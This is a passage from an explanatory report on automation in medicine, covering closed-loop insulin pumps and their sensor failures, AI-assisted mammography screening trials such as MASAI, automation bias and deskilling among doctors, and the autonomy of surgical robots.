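| Wilkinson and colleagues | Same system, meals announced | 66% | 69% |
| Vivera | Same system, meals announced | 74% | 82% |
| Booijink and colleagues | Usual treatment, mostly hybrid | 75% | 61% |

Wilkinson and colleagues' trial is the strongest of the three because it was the largest and longest. Participants who stopped announcing meals lost 2.2 percentage points of time in range, after adjustment for their earlier results. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 1.7, so the true loss could be as much as an hour and a half per day. The Vivera participants lost about two hours a day, but they started with very good control and so had more to lose.

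The Dutch result looks best, partly because glucagon lets the computer correct low blood glucose instead of waiting for it to pass. But Booijink and colleagues analyzed only 15 of the 20 adolescents and measured glucose with different sensors in the two periods. Some of the researchers also worked for the pump's manufacturer. The trial excluded anyone who lived alone at night or was unwilling to respond to alarms, so it does not show that the system is safe for them.

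Exercise remains a weakness of fully automated insulin delivery. Type1Better's *Can insulin delivery be fully automated?* describes a trial in which a fully closed system improved time in range by 6 points on average, and by about 13 in people with poor control. But during 82 supervised exercise sessions, participants had 16 lows that forced them to stop and take sugar.

Some developers now use neural networks as controllers. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes one that needs only 11 kilobytes of storage and imitates a conventional predictive algorithm. In 99 percent of cases, its small doses differed from the algorithm's by less than 0.032 units. Engineers can therefore check the network against a method they already understand. However, the trial included only six adults.

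The three big American pump makers do not yet sell fully closed systems. MedTech Dive reports that MiniMed has started the large trial it needs for approval, and that Insulet and Tandem planned to start theirs in 2026. An expert group published criteria for such systems in October. According to Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, a system has to work without mandatory announcements and keep glucose below 54 mg/dL less than 1 percent of the time. To reach the lowest class, it must also keep glucose between 70 and 140 mg/dL more than half the time. Trials must include a representative range of patients, because a system looks better if all its testers are highly motivated and eat few carbohydrates.

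### When the sensor or the tube fails

Most automated pumps rely on a single glucose sensor, as MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. In November 2025, Abbott announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors could read too low. The FDA, the US medical regulator, said Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, and the Dallas television station FOX 4 later put the number of injuries at 860. Abbott traced the problem to one production line. About 3 million sensors were affected in the United States, according to epocrates' *Abbott flags risk of inaccurate low glucose readings in some Libre 3* (2025), but none of the deaths occurred there.

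The FDA warned that people who trusted the false readings might eat sugar they did not need or skip insulin. A closed-loop pump can withhold insulin without anyone deciding to. If the sensor reads 65 when the true value is 200, the pump stops delivering insulin and glucose keeps rising. These sensors send readings to automated pumps, including the fully closed system tested in *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents*.

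A blocked or dislodged tube has a similar effect. The sensor correctly shows that glucose is rising and the algorithm increases the dose, but the extra insulin never reaches the patient. The algorithm may also count that insulin as delivered and so give too little after the patient replaces the tube. Pump users have no long-acting insulin in their bodies, so ketoacidosis can develop within hours.

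Software can fail outside the dosing algorithm. In 2024, Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that could crash and restart repeatedly, which drained the pump's battery. The FDA counted 224 injuries. A few months earlier, Insulet had corrected a phone app that ignored a decimal point typed as the first character, so a patient who entered .5 units could receive 5.

Manufacturers limit how much insulin the computer can deliver, and the pump stops or reduces delivery when the algorithm predicts low glucose. Suppose the sensor of the patient in the breakfast example reads 300 when her glucose is actually 110. She would need 3.8 units to bring a real 300 down to 110, but that dose could kill her at 110. If the computer can add only one unit in an hour, her glucose falls to about 60, which she can treat with juice if she notices the symptoms or pricks her finger to check.

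The same limit would make the pump nearly useless for a nine-unit dinner that the user hasn't entered. Fully closed systems therefore need looser limits than hybrid ones, which makes a false high reading more dangerous. Hybrid systems involve this trade-off too. Bellini reports that clinicians raise the maximum on one new pump, the twiist, so that it can correct high glucose quickly in people who rarely enter meals.

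If the sensor stops sending readings, many pumps sound an alarm and return to a preset dose, the steady background rate the patient would use without automation. This dose is not ideal, but it is usually safe for a few hours, so the patient can finish a meeting before replacing the sensor. This is a much better fallback than most drivers or pilots have. It offers less protection when the readings are wrong but plausible, because nothing triggers the switch to the preset dose.

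### Why the computer suits this job

A sensor that reads every five minutes provides 288 chances a day to correct the dose. Most corrections are small, and the next few readings show whether they worked. No person could keep this up day and night. In the Dutch trial, glucose was in the target range for 95 percent of the night with the automated pump and 75 percent with usual treatment, a bigger gap than during the day.

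Manual dosing also goes wrong for reasons that have little to do with ability. Lo Presti and colleagues note that patients forget meal doses, miscount carbohydrates, burn out, or feel ashamed to take insulin in front of others. Unlike a car that its driver must supervise, an automated pump is meant to let patients stop paying attention to diabetes for an hour.

Full automation means less work, but some participants in the trial described by Type1Better felt that it reduced their quality of life, control and flexibility. The October criteria give patients' own reports as much weight as their glucose levels, and the expert group accepts that some people may still want to dose for meals themselves, according to HCPLive's *What Would a Fully Closed-Loop System Do for Type 1 Diabetes?* (2026). Someone who has just ordered a large pizza can still give the computer a half-hour head start by taking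 a few seconds to type that in.

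## Breast-cancer screening with computer-assisted radiologists

A radiologist who overlooks a cancer on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, may not find out for a year or more, whereas an insulin pump gets a new glucose reading every few minutes and can correct a poor dose. Reading mammograms is also monotonous because nearly all of them are normal. Swedish radiologists find cancer in about 5 of every 1,000 women they screen.

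Many screening programs have two radiologists read every mammogram independently and discuss the case if either sees something suspicious. The second radiologist serves as a cross-check, like the second pilot in an airliner. But there are too few radiologists. New guidelines that extend screening to more age groups will add to their work, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German program. Hospitals have therefore begun to use software in place of some second readings, but a radiologist still decides whether to call a woman back for more tests.

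### The Swedish trial

The largest test of this idea is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with software, and later excluded 19 of them.

The software scored each woman's scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or higher. About 90 percent of scans went to a single reader, so radiologists did about 110 readings for every 100 women, instead of the 200 needed when two radiologists read every scan. The measured reduction in readings was 44 percent.

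*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The detection rates in the first row come from an earlier analysis.

| | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
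| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result, either before the next screening or within two years. Some of these cancers were visible on the mammogram and others grew later. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom radiologists did not recall for more tests.

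The trial tested removing the second radiologist from most readings. At least one radiologist read every scan, and Gommers told The ASCO Post (*Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*) that the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI". The software both sorted the scans and marked suspicious areas, so the results cannot show how much of the improvement came from each.

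The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret. With about 53,000 women in each group, radiologists using the software found roughly 75 more cancers at screening, but their group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Randomization should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so some 65 in the standard group presumably remained undiagnosed after two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, and finding them earlier may have helped. Others might never have caused illness, in which case treating them was unnecessary. Detecting either kind raises the measured sensitivity, which would have reached 78 percent even if the number of interval cancers had not changed.

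Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. These are worth finding early, though the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths. The next screening round should help show whether there was overdiagnosis, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the group screened with the software if it mostly brought diagnoses forward.

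### Not worse by more than a fifth

A non-inferiority trial is designed to show that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, whereas most trials are designed to show that the new method is better. Researchers use this design when the new method has another advantage, which in Sweden was less reading work.

The margin in MASAI was 20 percent, so interval cancers in the software group could be at most 1.2 times as common as in the standard group, or about 2.1 per 1,000 women instead of 1.76. The observed ratio was 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval, 0.65 to 1.18). The new method passed because the upper limit of the interval is below 1.2.

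The trial passed narrowly. With 88 interval cancers in each group, the upper limit would have been about 1.34 and the trial would have failed, even though the two methods had done equally well. The result is also consistent with interval cancers being 18 percent more common with the software, or about one more for every 3,200 women screened. A press release carried by ecancer announced that the software reduces later cancer diagnoses by 12 percent, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

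The evidence is still far better than any for flying at cruise with only one pilot awake, because interval cancers are common enough for a trial of 100,000 women to put an upper bound on the possible harm. Many Swedish regions already use the software, according to Lund University, and the method is spreading to other parts of Europe.

Studies of routine screening elsewhere also found higher detection rates with software. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) reports that detection in Denmark's program rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with software. It also reports that in a German study of 463,094 women, the rate was 6.7 with software and 5.7 without. Neither study randomized the women, so other differences may explain part of these gains.

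### When a pair beats its better member

MASAI seems to contradict the best-known review of how people and computers work together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone.

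The differences are expressed as Hedges' g, which puts experiments that used different measures on one scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the scores), with a slight correction for small samples. If a test's standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that the combination scored 2.3 points lower.

| Combination compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
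|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creative tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, when people were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, when AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In two tasks from a single research project, people and AI together outperformed either alone only when people were better than the AI at the task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the combination 69 percent. In identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the combination 90 percent. Malone's explanation to MIT Sloan (*When humans and AI work best together*) is that people who are better at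 a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

A simple model makes this explanation more precise. In more than 95 percent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person saw the AI's answer and made the final choice. Suppose the pair is right when both are right, wrong when both are wrong, and otherwise depends on the person to pick the right answer. If their errors are independent,

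accuracy of the pair = h × a + [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)] × c,

where h is the person's accuracy, a is the AI's, and c is how often the person picks correctly when only one of them is right. In the hotel task, people who always deferred to the AI would have picked correctly in 69 percent of such cases. The actual result implies that they managed about 60 percent, so their judgment made the answers worse. In the bird task, people who always trusted themselves would have picked correctly 61 percent of the time, and they managed about 86 percent.

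The review and the trial are compatible because they made different comparisons. No group in MASAI had its scans read by software alone, so the trial could not show whether radiologists with software did better than the better of radiologists alone and software alone. It showed that one radiologist with software did at least as well as two without it. That is closer to the comparison in the first row of the table, where combinations usually do better.

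The Swedish researchers also chose in advance which scans would get a second human reading, so radiologists did not have to decide how much checking each one needed. Only 3 of the 106 experiments had divided the work in advance. Their average g was 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so they show very little. The radiologists were also not clearly worse than the software. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023) found the software about as accurate as one of the two radiologists who had read the same scans.

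The averages in the review are a poor guide to current AI, because the systems have improved much since 2023 and the experiments varied widely even then. The results should continue to depend on whether the person or the AI is better, because people have difficulty judging advice from something more accurate than they are. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. They scored 76 percent with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023, and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, giving a person the final say will more often lower average accuracy.

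Average accuracy is not always the right measure. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors. For example, a radiologist who makes a few more small mistakes could be worth including if they catch a cancer that the software would always miss.

### When the software is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

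| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these scans wrong. The experiment does not show how often this happens in a clinic, because the suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 scans, a far higher error rate than real software has, and no patient's health was at stake. Part of the gap may also come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists, rather than wrong ones misleading them.

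Experience protected readers better against software errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a study of brain scans. When the software falsely marked a bulging artery, the share of scans that readers called normal fell from 63 to 23 percent among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63 percent among very experienced ones. The study had only nine readers.

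Radiologists can also miss a cancer because the software didn't mark it. Sánchez reports a study in which ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without software while a camera tracked their eyes. For cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 percent without the software and 39 percent with it. This is the more worrying result for the Swedish method, in which a single radiologist reads scans that the software has scored as low risk.

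Software can still improve the overall result if it marks enough of the cancers. Suppose a radiologist finds 80 percent of the cancers that the software marks when working unaided, and 95 percent with the marks. For cancers that the software misses, suppose the radiologist finds 71 percent unaided and 39 percent when using the software, as in the British study. If the software marks 90 of every 100 cancers, the radiologist finds about 79 without it and 89 with it. The two results are equal when the software marks about 68 of every 100. Below that, the cancers lost to automation bias outnumber those gained from the marks.

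Telling doctors about the problem does not reliably prevent it. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat. People follow wrong advice from human experts about as readily, which is a good reason for the two radiologists in a standard program to read mammograms independently.

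Software can also read scans independently of radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the software's result. Any scan the software scored high enough went to the group discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This approach found more cancers than two radiologists alone. It follows the 1951 advice that machines should monitor people, and it avoids biasing the first readings, but it doesn't reduce the radiologists' reading work.

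### Skill loss in colonoscopy

Automation bias affects doctors while the software is on. Bainbridge's ironies suggest a slower effect, in which doctors lose skills they use less because of the software. The best medical evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can draw a box around a suspected growth on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

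*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. A computer switched the software on for some days and off for others. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), with a 95 percent confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. With the software on, the rate was 25.3 percent.

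The drop may have had other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Doctors who work faster tend to find less, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study lacks data on how long the doctors spent looking. The patients also changed, but the second group had a higher share of men, who have more adenomas, and that should have raised the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. In a reply to letters, Budzyń and two colleagues described the study as designed to generate hypotheses.

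Two later studies did not find the same drop.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period when they used AI software. It counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before | With software | After |
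|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterward. The inexperienced doctors did better with the software but kept almost none of the gain without it, once the researchers accounted for which doctors did the examinations. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Norwegian colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped.

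The other study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, is closer to the Polish design because a Japanese hospital put the software in only half its examination rooms. Detection in the other rooms did not decline over three years, but the doctors may have been improving anyway, which could hide a loss. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without software. It suggests that the software's boxes draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The researchers had matched the patients but not randomized them, so this too needs a proper trial.

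If skill loss is real, it could also distort trials of the software. After the software arrived, the Polish doctors found adenomas less often than before, both with it (25.3 percent) and without it (22.4 percent). Comparing only those two rates, which come from the same months, would make the software look beneficial. A large American study avoids this problem because its comparison hospitals had no software. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at veterans' hospitals with the software and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at those without it. This supports a real benefit of about 5 percentage points.

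The same check is possible for MASAI. Healthcare in Europe reports that the Swedish program detected five cancers per 1,000 women before the trial, the same rate as in the group whose mammograms two radiologists read during it. There is no sign that radiologists' unassisted reading got worse and made the software look better by comparison. However, the trial lasted less than two years, and radiologists who train with software from the start may never develop the same skill.

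van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, recommend regular practice with the software switched off and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. They also argue that practicing a skill less is not harmful in itself, because doctors can spend the attention elsewhere. That holds as long as the software is available and right. A hospital that wants to keep working when its software fails needs doctors who can still do without it.

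### Second reader, sorter or sole reader

Screening programs can use software to replace one of the two radiologists, to sort scans by risk as in MASAI, or to read some or all scans by itself. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) gives the main results from ScreenTrustCAD, which tested replacing one radiologist and replacing both. The Norwegian study from 2023 estimated what would happen if radiologists no longer read scans with scores of 1 to 5. The reading counts below exclude group discussions.

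| Role of the software | Evidence | Radiologists' readings per 100 scans | Cancers found, compared with two radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader | ScreenTrustCAD | 100 | 4% more (0 to 9% more) |
| Sorter that also marks suspicious areas | MASAI | about 110 | 29% more (9 to 51% more) |
| Sole reader of scores 1 to 5 | Norwegian estimate | about 92 | up to 1.6% fewer |
| Sole reader of every scan | ScreenTrustCAD | 0 | 2% fewer (7% fewer to 4% more) |

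The table does not prove that sorting is best, because the studies had different designs and took place in different programs. The marks may account for much of MASAI's advantage, since a radiologist working alongside an independent second reader gets no help finding a cancer. But that radiologist is also not exposed to automation bias. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns of a subtler effect of sorting. Radiologists who know that a batch contains many cancers may unconsciously become quicker to call a scan suspicious, and presumably slower in a batch with few.

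Sorting also leaves radiologists with many scans that almost never show cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) found that the software version used in MASAI gave its top score, 10, to 87.1 percent of the cancers Norwegian radiologists had found. If there are 5 such cancers per 1,000 women and a tenth of scans score 10, one in 23 scans with the top score would show such a cancer, compared with one in 1,400 of the rest. The newer version gives the top score to 93.5 percent of these cancers, which would leave one in about 2,800 of the rest. Better software therefore makes the single radiologist's task even more like the long, uneventful watches that people do badly.

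### Reading without a radiologist

The case for letting software read some scans alone is strongest for the scans it scores lowest. In the Norwegian estimate, if radiologists had not read scans scored 1 to 5, they would have had 54 percent fewer scans to read and would have missed 15 of the 949 cancers they found. In a program that finds 5 cancers per 1,000 women, that is about one missed cancer for every 12,500 women screened. Another 74 cancers with these low scores appeared between screenings, but two radiologists had already missed those.

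Radiologists could spend the saved time on harder scans. If half of all scans went unread, 40 percent had one reader and 10 percent had two, radiologists would do 60 readings per 100 women, compared with 110 in MASAI. But the Norwegian study looked only at old scans, so it could not show how radiologists would behave with a different mix of cases, or whether women would accept a result that no doctor had checked.

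Evidence for letting software read every scan is mixed. *ESR Essentials* (2025), recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a study in which one system working alone beat 61 percent of 101 radiologists. Those radiologists were reading test sets, where people often do worse than at work. Software did only about as well as the original readers in real screening programs. In ScreenTrustCAD, software alone was non-inferior to two radiologists, but the study removed radiologists only from the first reading. Radiologists still discussed the scans that the software flagged and decided which women to call back.

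The 2026 comparison of software versions adds a reason for caution. The newer version gave the top score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found, but not to more of the interval cancers, which they had missed (44.5 percent received the top score, against 45.0 percent with the older version).

Another kind of screening already works without a specialist reader. Sánchez describes a trial in which software checked eye photographs from 900 people with diabetes for damage. The software found 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of people without the disease. Both results met the targets agreed with the FDA.

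If software becomes the only reader of low-risk mammograms, a fault in an update or a new X-ray machine could give many cancers a low score, and nobody would look at them. A screening program could guard against this by having radiologists read a random sample of low-scoring mammograms without knowing the scores. At the rate in the Norwegian estimate, 5,000 scans with scores of 1 to 5 would contain about one cancer that radiologists can see. If the radiologists found eight, staff would know within weeks that something was wrong, rather than waiting up to two years for the interval cancers to appear.

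## Surgical robots and the surgeon's decisions

Most surgical robots cut and stitch inside the patient but make no decisions. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million operations with the best-known robot, the da Vinci, in 2025, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026). A surgeon sits at a console and moves hand controls, and the robot's instruments copy those movements inside the body.

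Headlines often obscure who controls a surgical robot. Surgeons remotely controlled the humanoid robots that performed two surgeries in pigs, as the title of ACS's *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) makes clear. ABC News' headline, *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026), sounds as if the robots operated by themselves.

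### Levels of surgical autonomy

Researchers grade the autonomy of surgical robots on a scale much like the one for cars. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the 49 robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
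| 2 | Carries out a preprogrammed action for one task | 4 |
| 3 | Also proposes a plan for the individual patient, which the surgeon approves | 3 |
| 4 | Makes most decisions, with a surgeon supervising | 0 |
| 5 | Operates without a surgeon | 0 |

The three robots at level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and extract hair follicles for transplants. A higher level does not mean greater danger, since a remote-controlled robot working next to a major artery can do far more harm than one that extracts hair follicles automatically.

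The levels are also open to interpretation. *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) places bone milling at level 4, although it describes the same division of work, in which the surgeon approves a plan and the robot carries it out.

### Why bones and eyes came first

Before a bone-milling robot starts, the surgeon approves the plan and matches it to the position of the patient's bone. The robot then cuts a cavity for the implant while the surgeon watches. Bone keeps its shape as the robot cuts it, so a plan based on an earlier scan still fits. With other robots, the surgeon holds the tool. One used in knee surgery corrects unwanted hand movements so that the cut follows the plan.

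In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the treatment and positions the eye, and the lasers cut a flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. A tracker follows the eye, and the laser shifts its aim or pauses if the eye moves. An eye drifting at 10 millimeters a second moves 2 millimeters in the fifth of a second a person needs to react, but only 0.05 millimeters in the 5 milliseconds a fast tracker might need. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from a society of regulatory specialists, argues that taking the human out of the loop may be safer for such fast, precise work. People would then supervise by reviewing results across many patients.

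Soft organs are much harder for robots to operate on. A gallbladder stretches and slides when an instrument pulls on it, so the robot has to keep revising its movements. An earlier robot called STAR joined sections of bowel in four live pigs and placed its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons, according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*. But STAR relied on special markers on the tissue and rules that engineers wrote by hand.

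### Eight gallbladders

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot on examples of the work instead. The researchers, mostly at Johns Hopkins University, used a da Vinci robot controlled by a computer rather than a surgeon. To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon has to clip and cut the duct that drains it and the artery that supplies it. The team divided this part of the operation into 17 steps and recorded people performing them on more than 30 pig gallbladders.

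The computer has two levels of control. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, explains that every three seconds the upper level processes the latest images from the camera inside the work area. It then gives an instruction in words for either the next step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, or a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right. The lower level turns the instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement.

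To teach the robot to recover, people put it into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and recorded how to get out of them. Videos on the *SRT-H* (2025) project page show the robot trying again after missing the gallbladder, moving the clip applier back after overshooting, and correcting its aim after starting to put one clip around both tubes.

The robot completed all 17 steps on eight gallbladders it had not been trained on, while people only reloaded clips and changed tools. The upper level of its control system chose the right correction 70 percent of the time, but it could try again three seconds later. Another try can fix a missed grasp, but it cannot undo a cut through the wrong tube.

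The robot was about 41 percent slower than an expert surgeon, though its movements were shorter and smoother. The researchers altered the instruments for this comparison so that the tools did not clip or cut, which let the robot and the surgeon work on the same organs.

All eight gallbladders came from dead animals. In a living patient, breathing moves the organs, and blood can cover the duct when the robot needs to see it. The robot still performed well when the team used red dye as mock blood, but dye only changes how the tissue looks. Real bleeding continues until someone stops it, which makes a slow robot more dangerous.

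### Live animals in 2026

Yee and colleagues, from Seoul National University and the company Rosota, tested a learned system in live rabbits. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary handheld instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations of removing the appendix from four rabbits, then tested the robot on four others.

The robot completed the procedure in three of the four rabbits, controlling the instruments for 15 to 34 seconds each time. It cut with an electric current that heats the tissue. In the fourth rabbit, an automatic check on the arm's joints stopped the robot before it began, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four survived the week of observation.

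The robot could carry out each of the four phases, but the surgeon positioned the instruments and pressed a key to tell the computer when to move to the next phase. The researchers had built software to recognize the phases from video. On live rabbits, its labels matched the surgeon's only 24.6 percent of the time, about as often as random guesses would.

Yee and colleagues conclude that a robot must learn from live tissue to operate on it, though their evidence does not fully support this. Training first on dead rabbits made no difference once the system had all the live recordings, but they never trained a robot only on dead tissue and then tested it in a live animal.

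Live recordings are scarce, so other researchers are trying to use the many surgical videos that already exist, as in *SurgVIL* (2026), which shares an author with the gallbladder study. But the instruments' positions are hard to estimate from video alone. Yee and colleagues put the error of such estimates at 6 to 12 millimeters, and in their own simulations a depth error of less than 3 millimeters caused most attempts to lift the appendix to fail.

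Simpler tasks, such as steering the camera, are closer to routine use. A badly aimed camera can delay the surgeon but does not cut tissue. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a robot that steered the camera while surgeons removed kidneys from live pigs. The FDA has already cleared a system that keeps a chosen instrument in the center of the picture, according to *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, a presentation by an FDA official (Agler, 2026).

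### Evidence before the first patient

A surgical robot that has never operated on a person has no safety record like Waymo's, which comes from millions of miles of driving. Its developers have to rely on tests that resemble surgery, and a poorly chosen test can mislead them. Yee and colleagues compared several versions of their software by how closely each predicted the surgeon's recorded movements and by how it behaved in a simulator. As they let more of the image-recognition network adapt during training, the predictions got slightly better, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6 to 69 percent. Predicting a surgeon's next movement does not test what happens after the robot has made a small mistake of its own.

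Animal organs provide a better test if researchers count the results properly. *EndoRSI* (2026) reports 231 attempts to steer a flexible robot through pig windpipes. The researchers counted emergency stops separately from ordinary failures. They used only six windpipes, so they treated repeated attempts in the same windpipe as repetitions rather than as new animals. They also compared the robot with only two human operators, one experienced and one novice.

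The studies are still far too small to show that a robot is as safe as a surgeon. Eight successes in eight attempts rule out only failure rates above 31 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Serious bile-duct injury is commonly quoted as happening in about 3 in 1,000 gallbladder removals. Showing that a robot does better would take about 1,000 operations without such an injury, and no animal study will be that large.

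The first trials in patients therefore have to be safe even if the robot is worse than a surgeon. Developers could begin with tasks that are easy to reverse, such as moving the camera, then let the robot place clips with the surgeon approving each one, and only later let it cut. They could also count how often the surgeon has to intervene. Interventions are much more common than injuries, so developers would find problems sooner. Later trials could randomly assign patients to the robot or a surgeon.

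Remote-controlled robots could provide further evidence at no risk to patients. While a surgeon operates, software could calculate what it would do next without moving anything, and engineers could study where its choices differed from the surgeon's. Over thousands of operations, these comparisons would cover unusual anatomy that a small trial would miss. They could not show how the tissue would have responded to the software's movements.

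Regulators have not settled what to require. Lee and colleagues found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 cleared robots, because most manufacturers only had to show that their robot was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Equivalence is a poor test for a robot that makes decisions its predecessor left to the surgeon. Agler warns that adding autonomy may move a device into the FDA's high-risk class, where the manufacturer must prove it is safe and effective.

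In September 2026 the FDA published 50 pages of draft guidance on surgical robots, with topics including delays in the controls, clinical data and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). Industry and patient groups responded with questions about animal testing and simulation (RAPS, *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*). The agency held a workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots on December 2 and 3.

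### Whether a watching surgeon can step in

Most of these plans rely on a surgeon who can stop the robot. Agler lists two reasons this may fail: the robot may complete a mistake before anyone can interrupt it, and a surgeon who is only watching may lose track of what is happening. Drivers who supervise automated cars have both problems.

A surgical robot has a big advantage over a car because it can usually stop where it is, but the surgeon still has to react in time. The rabbit robot's controller allowed speeds of up to 50 millimeters a second. If the surgeon took half a second to hit the stop button, an instrument moving at that speed would travel 25 millimeters, easily enough to damage a neighboring organ. At 2 millimeters a second, it would travel only 1 millimeter. Whether the surgeon can prevent an injury therefore depends on how fast the robot moves near delicate tissue.

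Designers can also make the robot wait before any irreversible step. The gallbladder robot already pauses for people to reload clips, and it could pause for approval before each cut. Yee and colleagues also used automatic checks. The cutting tool delivered current only if the computer had requested it twice in a row, the tool's jaws were closed and the operator had enabled it, among other conditions. These checks work even if the surgeon's attention wanders, but they cannot detect whether the jaws are holding the right tissue.

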